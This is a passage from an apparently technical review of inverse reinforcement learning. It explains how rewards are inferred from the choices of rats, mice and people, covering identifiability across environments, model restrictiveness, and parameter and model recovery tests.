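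They find that the assumption of perfect choice is not robust to any error by the agent. If the mouse turns right on 69 percent of runs, the researcher would conclude that both sides are worth the same, because a perfect maximizer would mix its choices only if it were indifferent. The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust. Under this model, the most frequent action in each state is the best one. As long as that is true of the agent, the inferred reward has the right best policies, even if the agent's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes. A wrong temperature is harmless even by the stricter standard, because it only rescales the reward.

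Skalse and Abate place the soft-optimal model between the other two. The model can go wrong because it adds value to places with many options. Suppose a rat can enter a room with ten identical food wells or a room with one, and may eat from only one well. If the food in every well is worth 1, a Boltzmann-rational rat chooses each room half of the time. A soft-optimal rat at a temperature of 1 would enter the ten-well room on 91 percent of runs, because the extra options raise that room's smoothed value. A researcher who wrongly assumes a soft-optimal rat, and still values the food in the one-well room at 1, will therefore explain the even split by valuing the same food in the ten-well room at −1.3, as if the rat disliked it there.

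Researchers can study the planner separately by giving the agent a task whose reward they already know, for example by paying people for each point and checking how many steps ahead they plan. That helps only if people plan the same way in the task where the reward is unknown.

An inferred reward can be wrong when the assumed planner leaves out a common human bias, such as one that leads to procrastination. In an example by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it gives her a reward of −1, and having written it is worth R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never. But many people care a lot about a task and still leave it until the last day. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give a lot of extra weight to what happens immediately. Each day, the work then looks less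 unpleasant if they put it off until tomorrow.

Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's behavior. Like most IRL methods, the first assumed that she acted optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the paper. When she wrote it on the last day, the estimate of R went back almost to where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

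The second model was better for Alice but is also more flexible. A researcher could compensate by measuring how strongly she discounts in another task before watching her write.

### Where the noise comes from

The soft-optimal rule assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, but some real mistakes happen regardless of how much reward they lose. A mouse that ignores the maze on one run in ten and picks a side at random will never turn right on more than 95 percent of runs. At a temperature of 1, the inferred value of the right turn will therefore never exceed that of the left by more than 2.9, however much food the researcher puts on the right. Researchers can estimate how often a mouse ignores the maze from runs in which one side is obviously better.

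Researchers can also replace the agent's noise with their own. In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004), Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert did this to find out how much people mind errors of different sizes. This is hard to learn from ordinary movements, because we would also need to know how each person's errors are distributed. People aimed a virtual pea shooter at a target, and a computer scattered the peas according to a lopsided distribution the researchers had chosen.

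In an invented version, 70 percent of the peas land 1 cm to the left of where the person aims, and 30 percent land 3 cm to the right. The person's aim then reveals their loss function. Someone who wants to minimize the average squared error should aim 0.2 cm to the left of the target, while someone who wants to minimize the average distance should aim 1 cm to the right, so that most of the peas hit the target.

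Körding and Wolpert found that the loss from an error grew roughly with its square when the error was small, but more slowly when it was large. Many models of movement assume a squared loss for errors of every size. The result could have contradicted that assumption completely, but it supported it for small errors and counted against it for large ones. Körding and Wolpert still had to assume that people had learned how the peas scattered and chose the best aim, but they no longer had to guess the distribution of errors.

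### Measuring how much a model rules out

With so many assumptions, it can be hard to tell how much behavior a model still excludes. In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of observations it predicts correctly minus the share of all possible outcomes it allows. A theory that allows every outcome is always right, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

Selten's measure doesn't work well for models with adjustable numbers. Suppose a rat faces two mazes, with food on the right in one and on the left in the other, and the model has one adjustable number, the value of food. If we plot the log-odds of turning right in the first maze against those in the second, the model allows only points on a line. A line has no area, so by Selten's measure the model rules out practically everything. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*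 that the measure treats every such model as maximally restrictive, including those that come close to almost any behavior.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how close a model can get. They generate random behavior f that satisfies a few basic conditions, fit the model to it, and compare the remaining error with that of a naive rule:

δ(f) = (error of the best-fitting version of the model on f) / (error of the naive rule on f)

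The restrictiveness r is the average of δ(f) over many random behaviors. It lies between 0 and 1 because the model must include the naive rule as a special case. A model that fits random behavior no better than the naive rule has a restrictiveness of 1.

An unrestricted reward has a restrictiveness of 0, because if every action in every state has its own reward, the logarithm recipe fits any fully mixed policy exactly and the numerator is always zero. For the rat with two mazes, we can take the naive rule to be turning right half of the time and measure error by the squared difference in log-odds. If the random log-odds in the two mazes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, with the same spread, a model with only a value for food has a restrictiveness of 0.5. A model that also has a separate value for turning right can match both mazes exactly, so its restrictiveness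 is 0. With only one maze, the food model's restrictiveness is also 0.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied their measure to prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. The version they tested has three adjustable numbers, one for how value grows with money and two for how people distort probabilities. The data were people's certainty equivalents for 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person considers as good as the gamble. The naive rule predicted that this amount would equal the gamble's average payout.

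Prospect theory achieved 95 percent of the possible improvement over this rule. But its restrictiveness was only 0.29, meaning that it also removed an average of 71 percent of the naive rule's error on random data constrained only to stay within the range of the prizes and to favor better gambles. Its good fit to real data is therefore weak evidence that people value money and distort probabilities as the theory describes. The theory did fit real data better than it fit random data on average, so Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that it captures some structure, but not very much.

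The number of parameters is a poor measure of this flexibility, since three were enough to fit most of the random data fairly well. Removing the parameter for the value of money raised restrictiveness to 0.49 and only slightly reduced accuracy on the real data. The score also depends on which random behavior the researcher considers possible. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution of that behavior, restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. For gambles with three prizes, it was 0.50. Because a model's score applies to a particular set of situations, researchers should report the score and the situations together.

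Einsiedler argues that this measure leaves out part of a theory's content. Economists who use prospect theory have a good idea of plausible parameter values from earlier studies. Einsiedler found that the theory's mathematical form excludes little behavior, but that restricting the parameters to plausible values excludes most of what the form allows. Predictions using values from earlier studies, without any fitting to the new data, achieved about two thirds of the fitted theory's success. For disappointment aversion, a rival theory, such predictions achieved only 3 percent.

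An IRL researcher can add testable content in the same way. If an earlier experiment had estimated both the value of food and the temperature at 1, the bundle would predict that the rat turns right on 73 percent of runs. Even a single maze could then count against the bundle, for example if the rat turned right on 90 percent of runs.

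## Choosing environments that tell rival rewards apart

A single maze can provide evidence against an inferred reward if an earlier experiment has measured what food is worth to the rat. Without that measurement, the researcher needs a second maze. The three rewards that explained why the rat turned right on 73 percent of its runs (food is worth 1, turning right is worth 1, and log π, the logarithm of the observed probabilities) all predict a 73 percent chance of turning right on every later run in the first maze. After a million runs there, the researcher would know the percentage to within a tenth of a point but still couldn't choose between the three rewards.

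### The rat from the opposite side

If the rat starts from the opposite side of the maze, a right turn leads to the empty arm, so a rat that wants food should turn left. The table also includes a rat that likes the arm itself, perhaps for its smell, and a third maze in which the researcher moves the food instead of the rat.

| Reward | Right turns in the original maze | Rat starts from the opposite side | Food moves to the other arm |
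|---|---|---|---|
| Food is worth 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| The arm that first held the food is worth 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Turning right is worth 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| log π | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Potential-based shaping turned the food reward into the right-turn reward by adding 1 when the rat turned right into the food arm and subtracting 1 when it exited. If the rat starts from the opposite side, a right turn still adds 1 but leads to the empty arm, where exiting subtracts nothing. A left turn adds nothing but leads to the food arm, where exiting still subtracts 1. The shaping no longer cancels, and the two rewards predict different turns.

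The theorems below assume that the reward depends only on the state, or only on the state and the action, and not on where the action leads. This excludes bonuses for arriving in a particular place, which would still cancel.

Neither change separates the right-turn reward from log π. The two rewards differ by the same 1.31 at every turn, whichever way the rat goes, so a researcher could tell them apart only in a maze where the rat can choose how many turns to make.

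### How much evidence one choice gives

A researcher can calculate how informative a maze will be before putting a rat in it. If an action a has probability p(a) under the true reward and q(a) under a rival, the expected evidence from one choice is

Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The sum is over the available actions, and the unit is the nat, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the rat wants food and starts from the opposite side, this is

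0.73 × log(0.73/0.27) + 0.27 × log(0.27/0.73) = 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46

because 0.73/0.27 is e, whose logarithm is 1. If the two rewards start out equally likely and the rat's choices are independent, ten choices give expected log odds of 4.6 in favor of food, or about 100 to 1. In the original maze, p and q are equal and the expected evidence is zero.

The actual result will vary. Each left turn multiplies the odds by e and each right turn divides them by e, so seven left turns and three right turns give odds of about 55 to 1. In roughly one in ten such experiments, the odds after ten choices will be even or favor the wrong reward.

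Some changes to a maze are much less informative. Suppose the researcher keeps the original maze but ends half of the runs, at random, just after the turn. For a rat that knows this, food is worth only 0.5 at the junction, so the food reward predicts 62 percent right turns, while the right-turn reward still predicts 73 percent. The expected evidence is 0.028 nats a choice, so the researcher would need about 165 choices, instead of ten, to reach odds of 100 to 1. Lengthening the mouse's corridor has the same problem. If the pellet is worth 1 and the chamber 2, each choice gives an expected 0.04 nats against the rival reward that values them at 0.1 and 1, so reaching the same odds would take about 110 runs.

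### What experiments can settle

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a reward may remain unknown. Representational unidentifiability means that two rewards lead to the same best policies in every possible environment. Experimental unidentifiability means that their best policies differ in some environment, but the researcher hasn't tried one where they do. In one of their examples, an agent always walks to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on the way, is too. If the researcher adds walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must be rewarding.

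They prove that if the reward depends only on the state, two rewards are representationally the same exactly when one is a rescaled version of the other, with or without an added constant. Experiments can settle everything else, apart from the special case of an agent that is indifferent to everything. Their proof gives a procedure for a researcher who can make any action lead anywhere:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Keep the winners and repeat until one state, the best, is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
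2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds of each gamble until the agent switches. If it switches when the gamble has a 30 percent chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each experiment covers all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For a hundred states and a precision of 0.01, about twenty experiments are enough. The procedure assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and that the researcher sees what it would do in every state. It also requires environments that nobody could build, since no arrangement of walls in a maze can make a step from one corner end in the opposite corner.

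Two environments can be enough to tell rival rewards apart if the agent is soft-optimal. Its choice probabilities depend on the difference in value between options, so they show how strongly it prefers one, while a perfect maximizer's choices show only which one it prefers. Let t be the value of turning right rather than left, and f the value of the food arm compared with the empty one, both at a temperature of 1. The log odds of a right turn are t + f in the original maze and t − f when the rat starts from the opposite side. Half their sum is t and half their difference is f. If the rat turns right on 73 percent of runs in the original maze and 50 percent from the opposite side, then t and f are both about 0.5.

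But every pair of percentages fits some t and f, so we can use these two mazes to estimate t and f but not to test the model. A third maze with food in both arms could test it. The log odds of a right turn should then equal t, which means this rat should turn right 62 percent of the time.

The same kind of calculation lies behind the result of Cao and colleagues that at most one reward fits soft-optimal agents in two sufficiently different environments. In each environment, the reward equals the log policy plus a term that depends on the unknown long-run values. If the same reward applies in both, then for every state and action

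σ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = σ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. In a maze of a hundred squares with four moves in each, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behavior the same in both. Such environments are different enough for the result to apply. If no reward fits both policies, at least one of the researcher's assumptions is false. The environments may also differ only in their discount factors. A researcher can't set a rat's patience, but ending runs at random has the same effect as lowering its discount factor.

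It's hard to tell from this definition whether two particular mazes qualify, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that a researcher can calculate. For each action a, let P₁ and P₂ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, let β₁ and β₂ be the discount factors, and let I be the identity matrix. The researcher puts I − β₁P₁ and I − β₂P₂ side by side and stacks the results for all the actions into one matrix. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the maze of a hundred squares, that is 199. The calculation needs only the floor plans and the discount factors, so a researcher can do it before observing any behavior.

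The condition was easy to meet in simulations. It held for all 100 random pairs of environments, and for two grids that differed only in the share of moves subject to random drift, which was 20 percent in one and 40 percent in the other.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the full reward if part of the state changes by itself, whatever the agent does. A rat can't affect the weather, for example, so its liking for sunshine never influences which way it turns. Prediction may still be possible. The researchers simulated a grid with wind and found that observing agents under four wind patterns was enough to predict the best behavior under any other pattern, even though the reward remained partly unknown. In a model of a firm's investments, where the firm's productivity fluctuates at random, observing behavior at two levels of volatility was enough to predict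 behavior at a much higher level. They could also recover the firm's reward exactly if they assumed that it depended only on sales, capital and investment.

In some new environments, every reward that fits the earlier data predicts the same behavior, so testing the agent there can't help a researcher choose between those rewards. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for recognizing such environments in advance.

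### How different the environments must be

These results assume that the researcher knows the choice probabilities exactly. With a limited number of runs, two environments can pass the rank test and still be almost useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a simple example. An agent moves between places A and B and gets a reward of 1 for being in B. In one environment, it ends up in A 75 percent of the time, whatever it does. In the other, the chance is 25 percent, except that one action in A raises it slightly. Since its actions hardly matter, the agent acts almost at random, and the opposite reward, under which it dislikes B, fits nearly as well. The environments still pass the rank test, however small the effect of that one action. In a third environment, where the agent can control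 where it goes, the opposite reward leads to very bad choices.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behavior the same form a flat surface. All these surfaces contain the constant rewards, much as two pages of an open book share a spine. The relevant angle θ, which mathematicians call the second principal angle, is the smallest angle between the surfaces apart from this shared line. If the observed behavior falls short of the best under the inferred reward by at most ε in both environments, then in any new environment the inferred reward leads to a loss of at most

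ε / [c × sin²(θ/2)]

measured by the true reward. The constant c depends on the decision problem, and the proof also requires the agent to be soft-optimal and to visit every state. At an angle of 6 degrees, the bound is about 90 times as large as at 60 degrees, so the researcher would have to estimate the behavior far more precisely to get the same guarantee.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a simulated grid with a north wind in one environment and an east wind in the other. Stronger winds made the environments more different, and the inferred reward then worked better under a south wind and in a grid where the moves had swapped directions. They acknowledge that c can be so small that the bound requires nearly perfect fits, but the bound covers the worst case, and two environments may do better than it suggests. They also show that a reward inferred in only one environment works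 approximately in others that are similar enough. Tests of a reward should therefore avoid small changes to the environment, since a wrong reward will often pass them too.

### Choosing the next environment

Laboratories usually have a limited set of mazes. Amin and Singh suggest always picking the one that will rule out the most possible rewards in the worst case, given what the agent has done so far. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated a grid of a hundred squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best of more than a thousand attempts misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

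Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule for choosing environments when the agent is soft-optimal. The researcher first observes the agent in every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts still uncertain. They prove that the largest loss in any available environment then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of runs observed. After the initial phase, this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In environments outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many runs are added, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward. The proofs assume a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

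They compared several strategies on simulated agents, with ten environments to choose from and 100 observed runs. The table gives the largest loss across a thousand new environments, multiplied by 100. In the middle column, the ten environments were about equally different from one another, and in the right-hand column some were much more alike than others.

| Strategy | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
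|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Imitation of behavior in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing environments actively helped most when some were nearly identical and others differed more, because going through them in turn wastes runs on near duplicates. In the last two rows, the reward inferred from a single environment did worse than an imitation model that used no reward, which is a problem for anyone who expects such a reward to apply elsewhere.

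In another test, the agent looked for three goals in mazes drawn from a set of 100 random ones. Actively choosing mazes from the start worked as well after 20 runs as taking them in turn did after 100. The chosen mazes often had walls blocking every goal. In these, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it equally valued all the squares it could reach. An experimenter who wants to know whether a rat likes certain corners could likewise learn a lot from a maze without food.

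A better statistical method can't replace a second environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) use agents' behavior in one environment to find the best policy in another with different dynamics, discounting or temperature. The usual method estimates the reward and then solves the new decision problem. Hao and colleagues do both together, so that small errors in the reward estimate have less effect on the policy. They prove bounds on the remaining loss and illustrate the comparison with the usual method in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

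But they have to fix part of the reward in advance, as economists do with an anchor action. They fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A researcher who sets the rat's average at 0 in both arms attributes its whole preference to the turn, and so predicts 73 percent right turns from the opposite side. One who sets it at 1 in the food arm and 0 in the empty arm predicts 27 percent. Even if both researchers had unlimited data from the original maze and used the best available method, one of them would be wrong.

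### What has to stay the same in the laboratory

All of these theorems assume that the agent knows the new dynamics. A hungry rat that starts from the opposite side may turn right because it hasn't noticed the change. If it assigns probability q to the food still being on the right and 1 − q to the food being on the left, its log odds of turning right are 2q − 1. At q = 1 it turns right on 73 percent of runs, as often as a rat that enjoys turning right, and at q = 0.5 it turns right on half of them.

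To prevent this, the researcher can first block one arm at a time, so that the rat has to visit both arms from the new side, and then analyze only the later runs, in which the rat can choose freely. If the rat runs faster toward the food arm than toward the empty one on the blocked runs, before it can see or smell any food, it has probably learned where the food is. With people, the researcher can explain the new layout and ask a few questions about it.

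The rat's reward must also stay the same between tests. Suppose the rat has eaten more before the second test, so food is worth only 0.5. It will turn right on 38 percent of runs from the opposite side instead of 27 percent. A researcher who doesn't know this will calculate t = 0.25 and f = 0.75, and report that the rat slightly enjoys turning right. Researchers can avoid this error by mixing the two starting sides at random within each session, so that hunger and tiredness affect both equally. A new starting place may also frighten the rat, so the rat should get used to it beforehand. If problems remain, the maze with food in both arms can reveal them, because t and f will probably fail to predict what the rat does there.

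Finally, the rat's choices have to be as noisy in the new environment as in the old one. If an unfamiliar start doubles the temperature, the rat again turns right on 38 percent of runs, and the researcher makes the same mistake as with the well-fed rat. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, show that their guarantees still hold under such errors if an extra term is added, which grows as the agent's behavior gets further from what is optimal under the model. Rolland and colleagues extend their own results to a wider class of choice rules, but leave open whether any of these describes people better.

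The researcher can check whether the rat's choices are equally noisy in both mazes by adding the same simple choice to each, such as one pellet or two in neighboring trays. If the log odds of taking two pellets are half as large in the new maze, either the rat's choices have become noisier or it has become less interested in food. If the rat cares only about food, the researcher can correct for either change by doubling the log odds of its turns in the new maze before comparing them with those in the old one. If the rat may also care about turning, the researcher has to find out which change occurred, because noise weakens every preference while a full stomach weakens only the preference for food.

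## Testing the fitting method on simulated behavior

Two mazes may distinguish rival rewards in theory but not with the few hundred choices a laboratory can collect. The program that infers the reward may also contain a mistake. Before testing real animals, a researcher can check for both problems by simulating rats with known rewards and running the program on their choices.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe how to do this for models of learning. For an inferred reward, the steps are:

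1. Simulate agents with known rewards in the planned experiment, with the planned number of choices.
2. Fit the model to each agent's choices, with the same program that will analyze the real data.
3. Plot the recovered values against the true ones. The points should lie close to the diagonal.
4. Simulate agents from every rival model as well, and fit every model to every agent.
5. Count how often each model fits best, and arrange the results in a table called a confusion matrix.

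Steps 1 to 3 are parameter recovery, and steps 4 and 5 are model recovery.

### Recovering what food is worth

Rescaling the reward and the temperature by the same factor doesn't change the rat's choices, so the program can recover only their ratio, however many choices the rat makes. For a rat that cares only about food, this ratio equals the log odds of turning toward the food.

Many models of learning have just one parameter for this reason. For example, the basic model in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) has a parameter for sensitivity to reward and no separate temperature. An IRL researcher can set the temperature to 1 and report the value of food on that scale.

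How precisely the program recovers the ratio depends on the number of choices, n, and the probability of a right turn, p. The standard error, or typical size of the mistake, is about

1 / √(n p(1 − p))

| True log odds | Right turns | Standard error, 50 choices | Standard error, 400 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.67 | 0.24 |

If the true value is 1, 95 percent of experiments with 50 choices will give an estimate between about 0.4 and 1.6. Fifty choices are enough to show that the rat likes food, but not to distinguish a value of 1 from 1.5. With 400 choices, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2.

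Strong preferences are harder to measure. A rat with log odds of 5 turns right on 99.3 percent of runs. Over 50 runs, 71 percent of such rats never turn left, and the best-fitting value of food is then infinite. Wilson and Collins had a similar problem when they simulated players choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out 20 percent and 80 percent of the time. They recovered inverse temperatures between 1 and 10 well, but values outside that range less well. They recommend simulating the range of values that real subjects show, because good recovery elsewhere is of no use.

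Recovery tests also show when the data can't separate two parameters. For example, the rat's choices from the original start depend only on the sum of the value of food and the value of turning right. If the program begins with both values at zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the fit fastest, it will raise them equally and report 0.5 for each, whether the rat cares only about food or only about turning. A researcher who skipped the simulation might report that the rat likes both. If a simulated rat that cares only about food makes 200 choices starting from each side, the program recovers both values with a standard error of 0.11.

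Leaving a preference out of the model also causes errors, even if the researcher has no interest in that preference. Wilson and Collins simulated players who learned from rewards but also favored one side. They recovered the learning rate and the temperature much less accurately when they fitted a model without the side preference than when they included it.

Sometimes the model is sound but the program fails to find the best fit. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting even their basic learning model is a non-convex problem, so a program can get stuck at values that fit better than all nearby ones but are not the best overall. Wilson and Collins suggest running the program from many starting points and keeping the best result.

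### Reading a confusion matrix

The food and right-turn rewards predict the same choices from the original starting point, so the program has to pick one at random. It is right half of the time, no matter how many simulated choices it is given.

From the opposite side, a rat that wants food turns left on 73 percent of runs, and the food reward fits better whenever the rat turns left more often than right. With ten choices, and ties settled by a coin toss, the program picks the correct reward 93 percent of the time. The researcher doesn't need to know the exact values to get this result, as long as both must be positive. If negative values are allowed, the two models tie again, because a rat that keeps turning left might dislike right turns, so the experiment needs runs from both starting sides.

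Adding a third model, an indifferent rat that turns each way half the time, makes the matrix more informative. The table shows how often each model fits best after ten choices from the opposite side. All three rewards are fixed beforehand, so none can fit better by being more flexible.

| Model that generated the choices | Food fits best | Right turn fits best | Indifference fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
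| Food is worth 1 | 73% | 1% | 26% |
| Turning right is worth 1 | 1% | 73% | 26% |
| Indifferent | 17% | 17% | 66% |

Each row gives the probability of each result when a particular model is true. For example, the program recognizes 66 percent of indifferent rats. A researcher with a real rat knows which model the program picked and wants to know how likely that model is to be true. If the three models were equally likely at the start, we can find this by dividing that model's entry in the result's column by the column's total. A result of "indifferent" is then correct with a probability of only 66/(26 + 26 + 66), or about 55 percent, because many rats with real preferences look indifferent over ten choices. A result of "food" is correct about 80 percent of the time, or 68 percent if the researcher had expected half of the rats to be indifferent.

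Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities the inversion matrix. They simulated five models of how people play slot machines, and in their noisier simulation the two matrices gave very different impressions:

| Model | How often the method recognizes it | Probability that it is true if it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Presses buttons at random | 100% | 54% |
| Learns from rewards and tends to repeat choices | 30% | 97% |

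Wilson and Collins compared the models by a score that penalizes extra parameters. With noisy choices, the simple model often won even when a more complex one had generated the data, so its win was weak evidence that it was the true model. The complex model rarely won unless it had generated the data. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated players' choices less noisy, the models were much easier to identify. A researcher who simulates rats that are more consistent than real ones will therefore overestimate how well the method identifies the true model.

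### Models that fit well but can't produce the behavior

A model can win a fair comparison and still fail to reproduce the animal's behavior. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) therefore recommends a further test. The researcher names the behavioral effect that the model should explain, runs the fitted model on its own to simulate behavior, and rejects the model if the effect doesn't appear, even if it scored best in the comparison.

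Palminteri and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated learner that chose between two symbols. One symbol gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 15 trials these rates swapped. The learner gradually changed its preference. The researchers then fitted two simple models to its choices. The first usually repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches after one that wasn't. The second usually repeats the last choice, whether or not it was rewarded.

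The repetition model fitted better than the model that responded to rewards. Learners tend to make the same choice many times in a row, so their last choice is a good guide to their next one. When the learner changed its preference, the repetition model's predictions changed one trial later, because each prediction was based on the learner's actual previous choice. But when the researchers simulated choices from each model, the repetition model never tracked the change after the symbols swapped, because nothing in it responded to the swap, while the model that responded to rewards did track it.

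An inferred reward can also predict single steps well but fail to reproduce the whole behavior. Suppose a mouse takes the same twenty-step route to water on nine runs out of ten, and the fitted reward gives each of these steps a probability of 95 percent. A simulated mouse with this reward would complete the route without a wrong step on only 36 percent of runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so the reward doesn't explain how reliably the original mouse gets to the water.

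A fitted model may also perform a task too well when run on its own. Wilson and Collins simulated learners that ignored which of three pictures was on the screen, then fitted a model that took the pictures into account. The model predicted these learners' choices better than the choices of learners that did use the pictures, because the learners that used them were noisier. But when Wilson and Collins ran the fitted model on its own, it learned the task much better than the learners that ignored the pictures.

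This test has helped to locate the source of noise in people's choices. Palminteri and colleagues describe an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) in which people saw up to 16 tilted patterns in a row and judged which of two categories they came from. In one model, people weigh the evidence perfectly and make mistakes only when they respond, as the soft-optimal rule assumes. In the other, they make small mistakes with every pattern. In simulations, the variability of choices stayed constant under the first model and grew with the number of patterns under the second. People's variability also grew, which counted against the first model, though the second might still fail a later test.

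The result depends on which effect the researcher picks. Palminteri and colleagues also compared a standard learning model with one that repeats recent choices, and neither was complete. This time the learning model reproduced the change of preference and the repetition model didn't, yet the repetition model fitted better overall. The simulated learner's values contained noise, which made its successive choices depend on each other in a way the standard learning model couldn't reproduce.

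Palminteri and colleagues surveyed about 300 then-recent papers and reported that up to 82 percent of the modeling studies didn't include such simulations.

### Habits that look like unequal learning

Psychologists have argued for years about a finding that may partly come from the fitting method. In many experiments, people seem to learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices than from outcomes that contradict them. In the standard model, the estimated value Q of an option changes after each payoff r by

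α(r − Q)

where α is the learning rate. Researchers who allow different learning rates for good and bad surprises usually find that the rate for good ones is higher, which they call confirmation bias.

A habit of repeating choices can produce the same result. In an invented example, someone values two slot machines at 0.5 each, learns from wins and losses with the same learning rate of 0.4, and has a temperature of 0.2. After a win of 1, the machine they played is worth 0.7, and after a loss it is worth 0.3. Without a habit, they would play it again 73 percent of the time after a win and 27 percent after a loss. If a habit adds 0.5 to the log odds of repeating any choice, these figures rise to 82 and 38 percent. A researcher who leaves out the habit can match them exactly at the same temperature, but only with a learning rate of 0.6 for wins and 0.2 for losses, so the person appears to learn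 less from losses than from wins even though they learn equally from both.

Katahira pointed out this problem in 2018. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) proposed a model with both unequal learning rates and a habit, and reported that the model identified the true process in simulations. In *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri (2023) fitted this kind of model to data from nine experiments with 363 people. Including the habit significantly reduced the estimated bias, but the bias remained in most experiments and overall.

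That would have settled the matter if the combined model recovered the learning rates accurately. In the preprint *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) tested whether it does. They fitted a model with a habit but equal learning rates to each person's choices in ten published experiments. They then simulated 1,001 data sets per person from those fits and fitted the combined model to them. None of the simulated people had a confirmation bias, but the learning rates estimated with the combined model showed one in nearly every experiment.

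Part of the problem was that the usual fitting method assumes habits are probably weak. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated people with both processes, this method underestimated the habit and overestimated the difference between the learning rates by 0.031 on average. For comparison, they put the real difference at around 0.1 across the experiments. Without the assumption, the false bias in simulated people with equal learning rates was smaller but didn't disappear. In one common design, it remained detectable until each simulated person had made about 7,000 choices, while real participants usually make 200 to 400.

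They then used the simulations to correct the test. Instead of asking whether the estimated bias was above zero, they asked whether it was larger than habits alone would produce. The number of experiments with a significant bias fell:

| Measure of the bias | Usual method | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two learning rates | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Difference divided by their sum | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

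The bias was still significant across all ten experiments combined, so the artifact probably accounts for some of the published results but not for the whole effect.

Looking for a behavior that would distinguish confirmation bias from habit didn't help much either. Researchers had taken slow adjustment after a reversal as a sign of confirmation bias, but Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that simulated people with only a habit also adjusted slowly. Confirmation bias, unlike habit, can lead people to prefer a risky option to a safe one with the same average payoff, but in their simulations this preference appeared only when the bias was stronger than it usually is in people. Simulating a model can rule it out if it fails to produce an effect, but producing the effect is weak evidence for the model when a rival produces it too.

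An IRL researcher faces the same risk. If a rat tends to repeat its last turn and the model doesn't account for habit, the program has to attribute the repeated turns to some reward.

### Recovering a whole reward function

With hundreds of reward values to recover, the researcher has to decide how to measure success. It is better to test how well the recovered reward does in environments the program has not seen than to compare the true and recovered rewards entry by entry, which would penalize differences that no behavior could reveal, such as an added constant. The test is also better than ignoring every difference that doesn't matter in the original maze, which would count "food" and "right turn" as the same reward. Villin and colleagues tested recovered rewards in new environments in their simulations, while Amin and Singh compared the values themselves.

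Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, tested a method that they also apply to mice in a maze. They simulated nine tasks on a grid, each rewarding movement toward a different location, and inferred a reward for each task from the simulated behavior. As validation, they show maps of the nine true rewards next to the recovered ones.

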